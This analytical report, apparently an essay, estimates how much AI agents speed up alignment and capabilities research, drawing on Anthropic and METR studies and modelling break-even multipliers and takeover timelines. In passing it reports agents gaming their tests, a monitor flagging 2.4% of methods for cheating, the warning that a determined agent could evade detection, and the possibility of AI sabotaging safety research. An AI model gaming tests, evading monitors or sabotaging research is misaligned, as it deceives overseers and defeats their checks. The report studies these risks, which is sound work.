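The agents gained less than half as much per hour of work as the people did. This comparison understates the agents' performance, because the last part of a gap is usually harder to close than the first. The task speedup depends on how long the two people would have needed to reach 0.97, which nobody knows. If they would have needed a year, the speedup was far more than 4.

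Even a very large speedup of this task might have only a modest effect on a whole project. Suppose a project takes 20 weeks without AI: 8 to define the problem and build reliable tests, 8 to search for a method, and 4 to check the result and try it on larger models. If agents cut the search to one week, the project takes 13 weeks, and the progress multiplier is about 1.5 (20 / 13).

These durations are invented, but the division of labour resembles the one in the experiment. Wen and colleagues put substantial effort into making their tests hard to game, and the agents still gamed them. Faster searching doesn't shorten the work of preventing this, and may well add to it.

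### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

In Anthropic's second, broader experiment, published in August 2026, Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for training methods that reduce ten alignment failures, such as deception. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They trained small models, and each attempt could use about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

A method's score was the share it closed of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result, averaged over several benchmarks. The agents never saw the test questions. For all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved the model on a benchmark they didn't know about, and the methods chosen for further testing kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large. These results are better evidence of transfer than the April experiment provided.

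For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety had up to eight hours to propose a method. Each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

Anthropic reports in its own summary that, for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while proposals from six researchers closed 20% on average. The ratio is again about four, but it still isn't a speedup. It also compares the agents' best method in each run with the *average* human proposal. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

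The volunteers were also at a serious disadvantage because they couldn't test and improve their ideas. Chen and colleagues implemented each volunteer's proposal as written and scored it, while the agents saw their score after every attempt and tried again. For this reason, they don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They also note that the volunteers may not match the best alignment researchers, and that researchers at leading companies may have more time and resources.

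Each run produced roughly 150 scored methods, and picking the best one also inflates the agents' score. If all 150 were equally good and the measurement error for each had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the best-looking one would appear about 8 points better than it was. The researchers acknowledge this bias but don't estimate its size, which may be smaller than in this example.

The study also includes figures that come closer to a comparison of times. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea, and the people had up to eight hours to write theirs. Dividing eight by 6.4 gives a speedup of 1.25, well below 4. On the four failures where a human idea scored above zero and passed a check for damage to the model's other abilities, the agents needed 8.6 hours, slightly longer than the people were allowed.

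But 1.25 isn't a fair estimate either. The eight hours didn't include running the experiments, which Chen and colleagues did for the volunteers and the agents did for themselves. Counting that time would make the speedup larger. On the other hand, five agents worked at once, so they did 32 agent-hours of work in those 6.4 hours. The study was a good test of whether agents can produce useful methods, but it wasn't designed to measure how much time they save.

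In 30 further runs, agents given a human idea to start from did about as well as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. When work has good benchmarks, agents may therefore not need to wait for an experienced person to tell them what to try. That would reduce the share of work that AI does not speed up, but only for problems people already know how to measure.

Each agent's use of Claude cost Chen and colleagues only about $4 an hour, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. A company could therefore run many more agents, though probably with diminishing returns.

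A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. In most of these, the agent reran the same thing in the hope of getting a better score by chance. The researchers reported none of the flagged methods. They warn that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent could cause worse problems.

The methods weren't necessarily ready to use. The check for damage was supposed to protect the models' other abilities, but their measured performance at following precise instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These drops passed the check because the test was too small to distinguish them reliably from noise. An AI developer would want to investigate them before releasing the model, and the 48-hour search doesn't include the time that would take.

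### Fixing a production model in 60 hours

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a weaker model could align a stronger one, which is closer to what the published plans require. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet received most of its alignment training.

Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, which contained about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. Anthropic describes this set as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure.

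The result is impressive, but the 15,000 figure measures the training solution's efficiency, and Anthropic doesn't convert it into research time saved. Sonnet 5 was also improving the model's score on the same kind of audit used to judge the result, while Anthropic has to prepare a released model for many problems the audit doesn't cover.

Chen and colleagues expect this kind of progress to slow as the failures get harder to observe. With half-hour training runs, one agent can make at most 96 attempts in 48 hours. If a failure appears only when a model works on something for two days, the agent gets one attempt in that time. The agents' speed in August depended heavily on the problems having short experiments and clear scores.

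### What AI companies report about AI research in general

There is more evidence on AI research in general, and most of it comes from the AI companies. All the figures from Anthropic and OpenAI below are self-reported.

Anthropic measured the most striking speedup by asking each model it releases to make the code that trains a small AI system run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast.

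The figure of 52 measures how much faster the code runs, not how much faster the researcher works. A person who took a week to make the code equally fast would get the same figure. It also depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world training speedup. Because the test is the same each time, the result is still good evidence that Claude has become much better at optimising code.

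Anthropic also found that its engineers merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra work is less urgent than what people would have done themselves. In April, for example, Claude shipped over 800 fixes for a class of errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Nobody had planned to spend that long on the fixes, so they didn't move the company's goals forward by the same amount.

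In one incident, a routine upgrade crashed tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the cause in about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that this would normally take two to three days. Assuming eight-hour workdays, the speedup is 8 to 12 times. Anthropic chose this example, so it isn't an average.

Deciding what to do next is harder to speed up. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to suggest the next step at 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. A separate copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, preferred the model's suggestion 64% of the time. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time. Claude might therefore help researchers correct mistakes, but letting it make every decision would also replace many good choices with worse ones.

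### Can researchers judge their own speedup?

In Anthropic's March 2026 poll, the median employee reported producing four times as much with AI as without it. This is closer to a speedup than most of the other figures, because the question was about the projects people would have worked on anyway. But it relies on people knowing how long their work would have taken without AI.

Self-reported speedups can be badly wrong. In a randomised trial METR published in 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, but afterwards they believed AI had shortened their work by 20%. They had underestimated their time with AI by about a third (0.80 / 1.19 ≈ 0.67). If Anthropic's employees made the same error when they estimated a speedup of 4x, their true speedup would be 2.7x.

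The tools have improved much since that trial, so its result is not good evidence that AI still slows developers down. The adjustment only shows how much an error of that size would matter. The trial has also become difficult to repeat. METR reported in February 2026 that its newer estimates were unreliable because some developers were unwilling to submit tasks they might have to do without AI. The tasks where AI helps most are the most likely to be missing.

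METR has raised the same concern about Anthropic's safety assessments. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace even entry-level researchers. METR points out that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic relied on the survey because the model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests.

METR (2026) reviewed the report and concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its case. METR objected to the small sample and to how the survey framed its questions. It also said Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it can replace a researcher.

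### Does leading 26% of the work make research 26% faster?

In September 2026, Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude does. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, messages and other documents and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI divided the work, and a separate copy of Claude rated each kind of task.

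The ratings run from 0, for no AI involvement, to 5, for AI working entirely alone. Raj explains the two most important levels in *AI is now building AI*. At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of the work under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

In August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work, up from less than 1% in February, and it at least collaborated on over 90%. Nothing Anthropic measured had reached level 5. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary calls these findings the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models.

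This is clear evidence that AI does more of the work, but the speedup depends on how much time people save at each level of AI involvement. Suppose the percentages are shares of research time, the 26% led by Claude goes 10 times as fast, and 10% gets no faster. If collaborating with Claude doubles the speed of the other 64%, the overall multiplier is 2.2. If it makes that work only 25% faster, the multiplier is 1.6.

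The rise from less than 1% to 26% also matters less than it seems to. If that work was already collaborative and twice as fast before Claude took the lead, the change raises the multiplier from 1.8 to 2.2. Including time spent waiting for experiments would lower all the figures in these examples.

Because Claude did the rating, the index could also be consistently too high or too low. It is probably more useful for tracking changes over time than for its exact level, provided that newer versions of Claude don't rate the same work more generously.

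Anthropic reported that in one week in July, safety work received about 6% of its computing power for AI research, but about 12% of the computing power for research driven by AI. By this measure, safety work is getting at least its share of agents. The company cautions that computing power is an imperfect measure, and extra agents don't necessarily mean that safety research is speeding up more than other research.

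OpenAI reported in September that over half of the successful agent tasks in the 4-to-8-hour range still needed human intervention, so AI can do a lot of the work without freeing people completely. A person who has to step in may need to keep following the task, which uses up some of the time saved. The figure covers only successful tasks, and when an agent fails, someone may have to redo the work.

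### How close is research to going twice as fast?

Anthropic has reason to estimate the progress multiplier because its safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judged that the model hadn't crossed this threshold and wasn't close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers. In September, the company again found no sustained doubling.

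METR's figure of nearly 2, published two months later, is compatible with Anthropic's finding that its speedup had not passed 2. METR's figure is more useful because Anthropic's finding would fit a speedup of 1.2 as well as one of 1.9. METR is also an outside organisation, although it has to rely on access to the company it is assessing.

Earlier in 2026, Todd reached a more cautious conclusion in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* He thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress much. He also warned that a large, temporary increase in training compute can produce an unusually good result, which doesn't by itself mean that AI is speeding up research.

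*AI 2027* put the multiplier at 1.5 in early 2026 and 2 by January 2027. Nobody measured the first figure at the time, but indirect evidence makes it plausible. If half of a research project is waiting for experiments and AI speeds up only the other half, the fourfold gain from Anthropic's March poll gives a multiplier of 1.6, and the gain of 2.7, adjusted for METR's trial, gives 1.5. With less waiting, the multiplier would be higher.

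The second figure is better supported. If METR's figure refers to algorithmic progress, a speedup of nearly 2 in November roughly matches the scenario. If it refers to all improvement in the models, including the part that comes from more computing power, reality would be slightly ahead of the scenario, which reaches an overall pace of 2 only in January 2027, with Agent-2.

A reasonable estimate for late 2026 is therefore a speedup of about 2x (perhaps 1.5x to 3x) for capabilities research at Anthropic. No comparable estimate exists for other companies. For alignment, the two experiments support a high task speedup on problems that can be tested quickly and scored reliably. The only estimates for a whole alignment research agenda are still the personal ones of 1.5x to 5x.

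The table sorts the main results by what they measure. Some fit none of the three categories, because they compare the quality of results.

| What it measures | Result | Number | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of a result | Wen and colleagues, weak-to-strong supervision | 97% of the gap closed, against 23% | Self-reported by Anthropic |
| Quality of a result | Chen and colleagues, deception | 85% of the gap closed, against 20% | Self-reported by Anthropic |
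| Quality of a result | Training code, April 2026 | Code runs 52 times as fast | Self-reported by Anthropic |
| Task speedup | Finding the cause of crashed training jobs | 8 to 12 times, in one case | Self-reported by Anthropic |
| Task speedup | Output with AI, March 2026 poll | 4 times, by employees' own estimate | Self-reported by Anthropic |
| Task speedup | Randomised trial with 16 developers, 2025 | 0.84 times, a slowdown | METR |
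| Share of work | R&D Automation Index, August 2026 | Claude leads 26% | Self-reported by Anthropic |
| Share of work | Successful 4-to-8-hour agent tasks | Over half needed human intervention | Self-reported by OpenAI |
| Progress multiplier | Pace of AI research, September 2026 | No sustained doubling | Self-reported by Anthropic |
| Progress multiplier | Improvement of Anthropic's models, November 2026 | Nearly 2 | METR |

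## How much do the conclusions change when the multiplier changes?

The less time a plan leaves for safety work, the more its conclusion depends on the alignment multiplier. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* no longer works as written if its first multiplier falls from 20 to 10. Amodei's case for an extra year or two holds at any multiplier. The conclusions of the other two plans depend at least as much on how much research alignment needs as on the multiplier, and neither plan estimates that amount.

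### The break-even multiplier

None of the four documents checks whether its speedup is large enough for the job, so the simple model below is this report's own. *R* is the research needed, in years of work by the same developer without AI. *L* is the calendar time available. The break-even multiplier is the smallest alignment multiplier at which the research fits:

**break-even multiplier = *R* / *L***

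| Research needed (*R*) | 2 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 24 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 years | 60 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| 30 years | 180 | 60 | 30 | 15 |

Fitting four years of research into a two-month lead requires a multiplier of 24, and fitting ten years into one year requires 10. The values of *R* are examples, because nobody knows the real one. METR's figure of nearly 2 for capabilities research at Anthropic is just below the smallest multiplier in the table. The personal estimates for alignment work range from 1.5 to 5, and even the highest is enough for only three of the table's twelve cells.

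*L* is usually shorter than the lead. The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* advises a company to save part of its lead for after it hands the work over to AI systems, because those systems will still have to make their own successors safe while rivals catch up. If a company with a six-month lead saves two months, *L* falls to four months, and the break-even multiplier for four years of research rises from 8 to 12.

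### Work that AI cannot shorten

If AI doesn't speed up 10% of the work, Amdahl's law limits the overall multiplier to 10, however fast AI does the rest. A multiplier of 24 requires that share to be below about 4% (1/24), even if AI does everything else instantly. If AI does everything else 100 times faster, the share has to be below 3.2%. At 30 times faster, the speed that *AI 2027* gives its superhuman coder, it has to be below 1%.

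The work that AI can't shorten takes *u* × *R* months, and that alone has to fit into the available time.

| Unaccelerated share (*u*) | Shortest possible time if *R* is 4 years | If *R* is 10 years | If *R* is 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 months | 1.2 months | 3.6 months |
| 4% | 1.9 months | 4.8 months | 14 months |
| 10% | 4.8 months | 12 months | 36 months |
| 20% | 9.6 months | 24 months | 72 months |

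At a share of 10%, a two-month lead is too short for even the smallest of these problems. For a ten-year problem, a company that already has very fast AI researchers could save seven months by cutting the share from 10% to 4%, for example by deciding faster or finding shorter experiments. Adding more AI researchers would save it almost no time.

Some alignment work is hard to speed up because each step depends on the one before. *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* puts most theoretical work on understanding intelligence in this group. Extra copies of an AI researcher don't help much with such work, although copies that think faster do.

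The same piece points out that the speedup can start early for research that people can split into short tasks. It cites an estimate from the AI Futures Project that AI would have to handle projects of 130 work-years before it could replace a leading company's coders. If replacing alignment researchers requires about the same ability, AI could do it around 2031. An agenda made of tasks that take a few hours could have a high multiplier well before then, but one that consists of a single long argument would not have one until about that time.

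### How much progress does more effort buy?

The share of the work that isn't accelerated limits the multiplier. One can estimate how close a developer gets to that limit from the exponent that links effort to progress. Aschenbrenner's tenfold speedup from a millionfold increase in effort implies an exponent of 1/6. Nobody has measured the exponent for alignment, and small changes in it have large effects on the speedup.

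| Exponent | Multiplier from a millionfold effort | Time for 4 years of research | Time for 10 years of research | Increase in effort that gives a multiplier of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 12 months | 30 months | 63 trillion times |
| 1/6 | 10 | 4.8 months | 12 months | 190 million times |
| 0.3 | 63 | 0.8 months | 1.9 months | 40,000 times |

A two-month lead is long enough for ten years of research if the exponent is 0.3, but even a two-year lead is too short if it is 0.1. The evidence on how well labour can replace computing power is compatible with both values.

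*Some thoughts on automating alignment research* contains the most explicit published model of what developers can do with a lead, though it measures effort rather than progress. In the model, a cautious group of developers keeps its lead until going further would create a significant risk of AI taking over. The group then stops all capabilities work and puts everything into alignment. Its AI took a year to train on a quarter of the world's AI chips (as of early 2023), and copies running on those same chips would produce about 20 million tokens a second.

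The post assumes that 100 tokens advance alignment as much as one second of a human researcher's time. It concludes that every month of lead is worth 15,000 researchers working for 15 months. Each month counts as 15 because the copies think five times as fast as a person and work three times as many hours. The post's inputs seem to give about 46,000 researchers rather than 15,000, because the post leaves the longer hours out of its headcount. This error is small compared with the uncertainty about the 100-token figure, which the author "more-or-less made up".

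If 300 people would otherwise do the work, the post's 15,000 researchers working at 15 times the pace represent 750 times as much effort. An exponent of 1/6 gives a multiplier of 3, and an exponent of 0.3 gives 7. With 46,000 researchers, the multipliers are about 4 and 10. A six-month lead would therefore yield between 1.5 and 5 years of the field's normal progress. These estimates may be too low, because the exponent treats faster thinking as equivalent to adding people.

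The post also considers a much larger model, trained with 1,000 times the computing power in a third of the time. The group could then run 100 times as many copies, or 1.5 million researchers. With an exponent of 1/6, the hundredfold increase only about doubles the multiplier.

### When capabilities speed up too

So far, *L* has been a fixed amount of time. But if nobody pauses, the time left depends on how fast AI becomes more capable. Suppose that dangerous systems are *G* years away at the human pace of research. They arrive after *G* divided by the capability multiplier, and alignment research goes on until then:

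**alignment research done in time = *G* × alignment multiplier / capability multiplier**

Without a pause, only the ratio of the two multipliers matters. If they are equal, the developer gets *G* years of alignment research whether both are 2 or 200. The next table assumes that alignment needs ten years of research and that danger is five years away at the human pace.

| Capability multiplier | Alignment multiplier | Time until danger | Alignment research done by then | Pause that would allow the rest |
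|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 years | 5 years | 2.5 years |
| 10 | 10 | 6 months | 5 years | 6 months |
| 10 | 3 | 6 months | 1.5 years | 2 years 10 months |
| 10 | 20 | 6 months | 10 years | None |

Speeding up alignment and capabilities research equally doesn't bring the developer any closer to finishing the alignment work in time, but it makes a pause much more productive. At a multiplier of 10, a six-month pause allows as much alignment research as five years would without the speedup. A developer that can't or won't pause has to speed up alignment relative to capabilities instead, by moving people and computers from capabilities to alignment.

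The cancellation is exact only if better algorithms alone bring the danger closer. In *AI 2027*, computing power matters too, so an algorithmic multiplier of 10 makes overall progress only 5.5 times as fast. With an alignment multiplier of 10, the developer in this example would finish about nine of the ten years of research before the danger arrived, instead of five.

Which field speeds up first can matter more than the size of the multipliers. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* compares two futures. In the safer one, AI accelerates alignment research in 2030 but doesn't accelerate capabilities research until 2032, because progress in capabilities still depends mostly on bigger computers. In the other, alignment research doesn't get large speedups until 2032, when it is already far behind capabilities research.

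In the example above, the outcome depends heavily on which kind of research speeds up first. If alignment research goes ten times as fast for two years while capabilities research stays at the human pace, the developer completes 20 years of alignment research and danger is still three years away. If capabilities research gets the tenfold speedup first, danger arrives after six months, when alignment researchers have done only six months of work.

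A commenter on *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* disagrees with its forecast that capabilities research will mostly speed up first. The commenter argues that AI will for a time be excellent at tasks that take hours but fail at tasks that take months. Many alignment projects could still make good use of such AI, while capabilities research would struggle to. This seems to be an advantage for alignment, but only for projects that people can split into tasks that take hours.

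### How fast could the danger arrive?

The capability multiplier is very uncertain. Kokotajlo and Lifland say they didn't have time to model the uncertainty about their multipliers. Their takeoff forecast gives wide date ranges, but those ranges don't account for this uncertainty, so they are probably still too narrow.

The AI Futures Project examined the question more carefully in its December 2025 model. In the earlier forecast, each doubling of the multiplier took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the one before if only improvements in research taste drive it. Doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations, and 17% are at least as extreme as the earlier forecast.

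For example, suppose the first doubling takes two months. Ten doublings then take six and a half months if each takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, and more than four years if each takes 1.2 times as long. An alignment team with a steady multiplier of 5 would do less than three years of research in the first case and about 22 years in the second. The new model also includes growth in computing power, which makes its takeoffs faster than this example suggests. Even so, a modest change in one assumption about capabilities can matter more to an alignment team than doubling its speed.

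The project also corrected a mistake in its older forecast of when superhuman coders would arrive. It had assumed that if AI permanently doubled research productivity, software would permanently improve twice as fast. But improvements get harder to find, so part of the gain fades. The project now thinks AI will speed up capabilities less before it can automate all coding, which makes the median date about two years later. *R* / *L* has the same weakness if *R* is extrapolated from early progress, because the last problems in alignment may be harder than the first ones.

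Slowing down capabilities has a drawback that a simple model of *L* leaves out. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* criticises the AI Futures Project's proposal to delay superintelligence to 2040, because it would pause software progress from about 2030 while computing power kept growing. Computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033, and about 100-fold again by 2040. The extra computing power could help with safety research, but if the agreement broke down, AI could improve much faster than it would have in 2030.

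In the example with danger five years away, capabilities research at a multiplier of 10 would reach it in six months. If the extra computers raised the multiplier to 100, it would take 18 days. A long pause is therefore a good bet only if it is likely to hold until alignment researchers have finished, or if they get enough done early.

### Which plan's conclusion reverses most easily?

The table ranks the four plans from most to least sensitive to the multiplier. It uses ten years for *R*, the amount of research alignment needs, except for the slowdown ending, which implies its own value.

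| Plan | Time available | Multiplier | Point at which the conclusion reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown ending of *AI 2027* | 2 months to the first aligned model | 20 | Just below 20 |
| OpenAI's Superalignment plan | The last of 4 years | 10, the bottom of Leike's range | Below 7 |
| *Situational Awareness* | 2 years | 10, borrowed from capabilities | Below 5 |
| Amodei's call for a slowdown | 1 to 2 extra years | 5 to 20, borrowed from biology | Never |

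The slowdown ending is the most sensitive to the multiplier because it has no time to spare. With a multiplier of 20, OpenBrain gets 40 months of research done in November and December, and by then its rival, DeepCent, has caught up. A multiplier of 10 would delay the first aligned model until the end of February. With a multiplier of 5, the same work would take eight months and end in late June. DeepCent's model is making research 150 times as fast by February, so American cyberattacks would then have to hold it back for months longer than they do in the story.

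The takeoff forecast gives a superhuman coder a multiplier of 5, so 5 is not a pessimistic assumption. The story's multiplier of 20 is for AI research in general, and its ending would be in doubt if alignment research gained only half as much from AI as capabilities research does.

OpenAI's plan can look either comfortable or hopeless depending on *R*, the years of research the problem needs, which the plan doesn't specify. A ten-year problem requires a multiplier of 7 in the last year, which is possible only if no more than 14% of the work is unaccelerated. A 30-year problem requires a multiplier of 27 in that year, which lowers the limit to just under 4%. With the same AI, staff and deadline, the lower end of Leike's range is enough for the ten-year problem but not for the 30-year one.

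For *Situational Awareness*, the length of the lead matters most. Aschenbrenner hopes for a two-year lead but warns about a lead of only two months. The table combines each of these leads with each of the three exponents.

| Lead | Research done at an exponent of 0.1 | At 1/6 | At 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.7 years | 1.7 years | 10.5 years |
| 6 months | 2 years | 5 years | 32 years |
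| 2 years | 8 years | 20 years | 126 years |

At Aschenbrenner's assumed tenfold speedup, a developer with a two-year lead could do 20 years of research, twice what a ten-year problem requires. With a two-month lead, it could do less than a fifth of the required work. His argument that the United States needs a large lead therefore doesn't depend much on whether the multiplier is exactly 10. A large lead would become less important only if the multiplier were much higher than he assumes.

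If Amodei's range of 5 to 20 for biology also applied to alignment, one extra year would provide 5 to 20 years of research, and two extra years would provide 10 to 40. One extra year would then be enough for a problem that needs four years of research, even at a multiplier of 5, but two extra years would be enough for a problem that needs 30 years at a multiplier of 20 and not at 5. A low multiplier would give Amodei a reason to ask for even more time. His current request makes sense in all these cases because he doesn't claim that a year or two would be enough, only that it would greatly reduce the risk.

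### What matters more than the multiplier

A sharp break-even point makes the conclusions look more certain than they are, since *R* is unknown. We can allow for this by assuming that *R* lies between 1 and 100 years, with every doubling in that range equally likely. The table then gives the chance that the research fits.

| Time available | Multiplier of 5 | Multiplier of 10 | Multiplier of 20 |
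|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0% | 11% | 26% |
| 6 months | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| 2 years | 50% | 65% | 80% |

Within the range, doubling the multiplier and doubling the time each add about 15 percentage points. But governments and companies can decide to take more time, whereas a company can't simply decide to have AI researchers that are twice as good. Two years and two months also differ by a factor of 12, which is larger than most disagreements about the multiplier.

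More time is useful only while the lead lasts. *Some thoughts on automating alignment research* warns that if someone steals the leader's models, the whole lead disappears at once. No multiplier can make up for that, because *L* is then zero. A leader may also have to release products to pay for its training runs, which is likely to reveal some of its methods.

The research also has to be right. If there is a 50% chance that the AI systems' work is unsound, because they are sabotaging it or because nobody has noticed a mistake, the 65% chance for two years at a multiplier of 10 falls to about 32%. Doubling the multiplier to 20 would raise that to 40%, while raising the chance of sound research to 75%, with the multiplier still at 10, would raise it to 49%. A developer in this position should therefore spend its effort on checking the research.

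A higher multiplier can make the AI researchers' work harder to check. Lermen estimates that 10,000 AI researchers would write about a trillion tokens a day, while 1,000 people reading full-time could read about 100 million words, roughly one ten-thousandth of the output. If the number of AI researchers grows in line with the world's AI chips, that share falls to about one millionth within four years.

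The roadmap predicts that human understanding would become the main limit at about the point where AI could take over safety research, even though people can learn a lot from summaries and samples if they can trust whoever prepares them. Smarter systems wouldn't get more research done after that, because the company would have to hold them back until people had understood the results. In that case, the alignment multiplier would stop rising even as the systems kept getting better.

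This may be why people who expect large speedups still worry about short leads. The roadmap is for a responsible company with a lead of 1 to 12 months, and it says an AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome even if the company follows the plan. Greenblatt estimates the risk of a takeover at 7% in his ten-year Plan A and 75% in Plan E, where hardly anyone makes an effort. His plans also differ in political support and staffing, so time alone doesn't explain the 68-point gap. But the gap does suggest he thinks circumstances matter a great deal, even with similar AI systems.

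### Does this arithmetic miss breakthroughs?

*R* / *L* assumes that people could eventually do all the research themselves. Kokotajlo and Lifland question this in their forecast because they expect AI systems to make discoveries that human civilisation could never have made, just as people have made discoveries that chimpanzees never could. The multiplier for such a discovery is infinite, and they say they aren't sure how to handle this. They suggest reading their figure of 1,000,000 for 2035 as a kind of average over fields where the multiplier is 1,000, much higher or infinite.

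If alignment depends on a discovery that people could never make without AI, *R* is infinite, and giving them more years to work alone is useless. This is a fair objection to long delays without AI help, but a much weaker argument for hurrying, because people who could never have found the answer may also be unable to tell whether it is correct.

Alignment might also depend on a breakthrough that people could make, but at an unpredictable time. Suppose such an idea turns up at random, on average once in 30 years of research without AI. Two months of research at a multiplier of 20 would then give a 10% chance of finding it, and two years at a multiplier of 10 would give a 49% chance. There is no break-even point, because a higher multiplier always improves the odds, but no plausible value makes a two-month plan likely to succeed.

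*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* raises a different problem, which is that *R* assumes work by people and work by AI can be added together. The post argues that many calls for a pause rest on the same assumption, since people who want to buy time usually expect research to go faster later. In the post's multiplicative model, work that people do in advance is more valuable because it also makes them better at directing AI researchers.

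Suppose people do two years of research before a six-month pause and the whole problem takes ten years. If their work only reduces the research left to do, the break-even multiplier falls from 20 to 16. If it also teaches them to direct AI researchers twice as well, the developer needs AI that would have given a multiplier of only 8 without that preparation.
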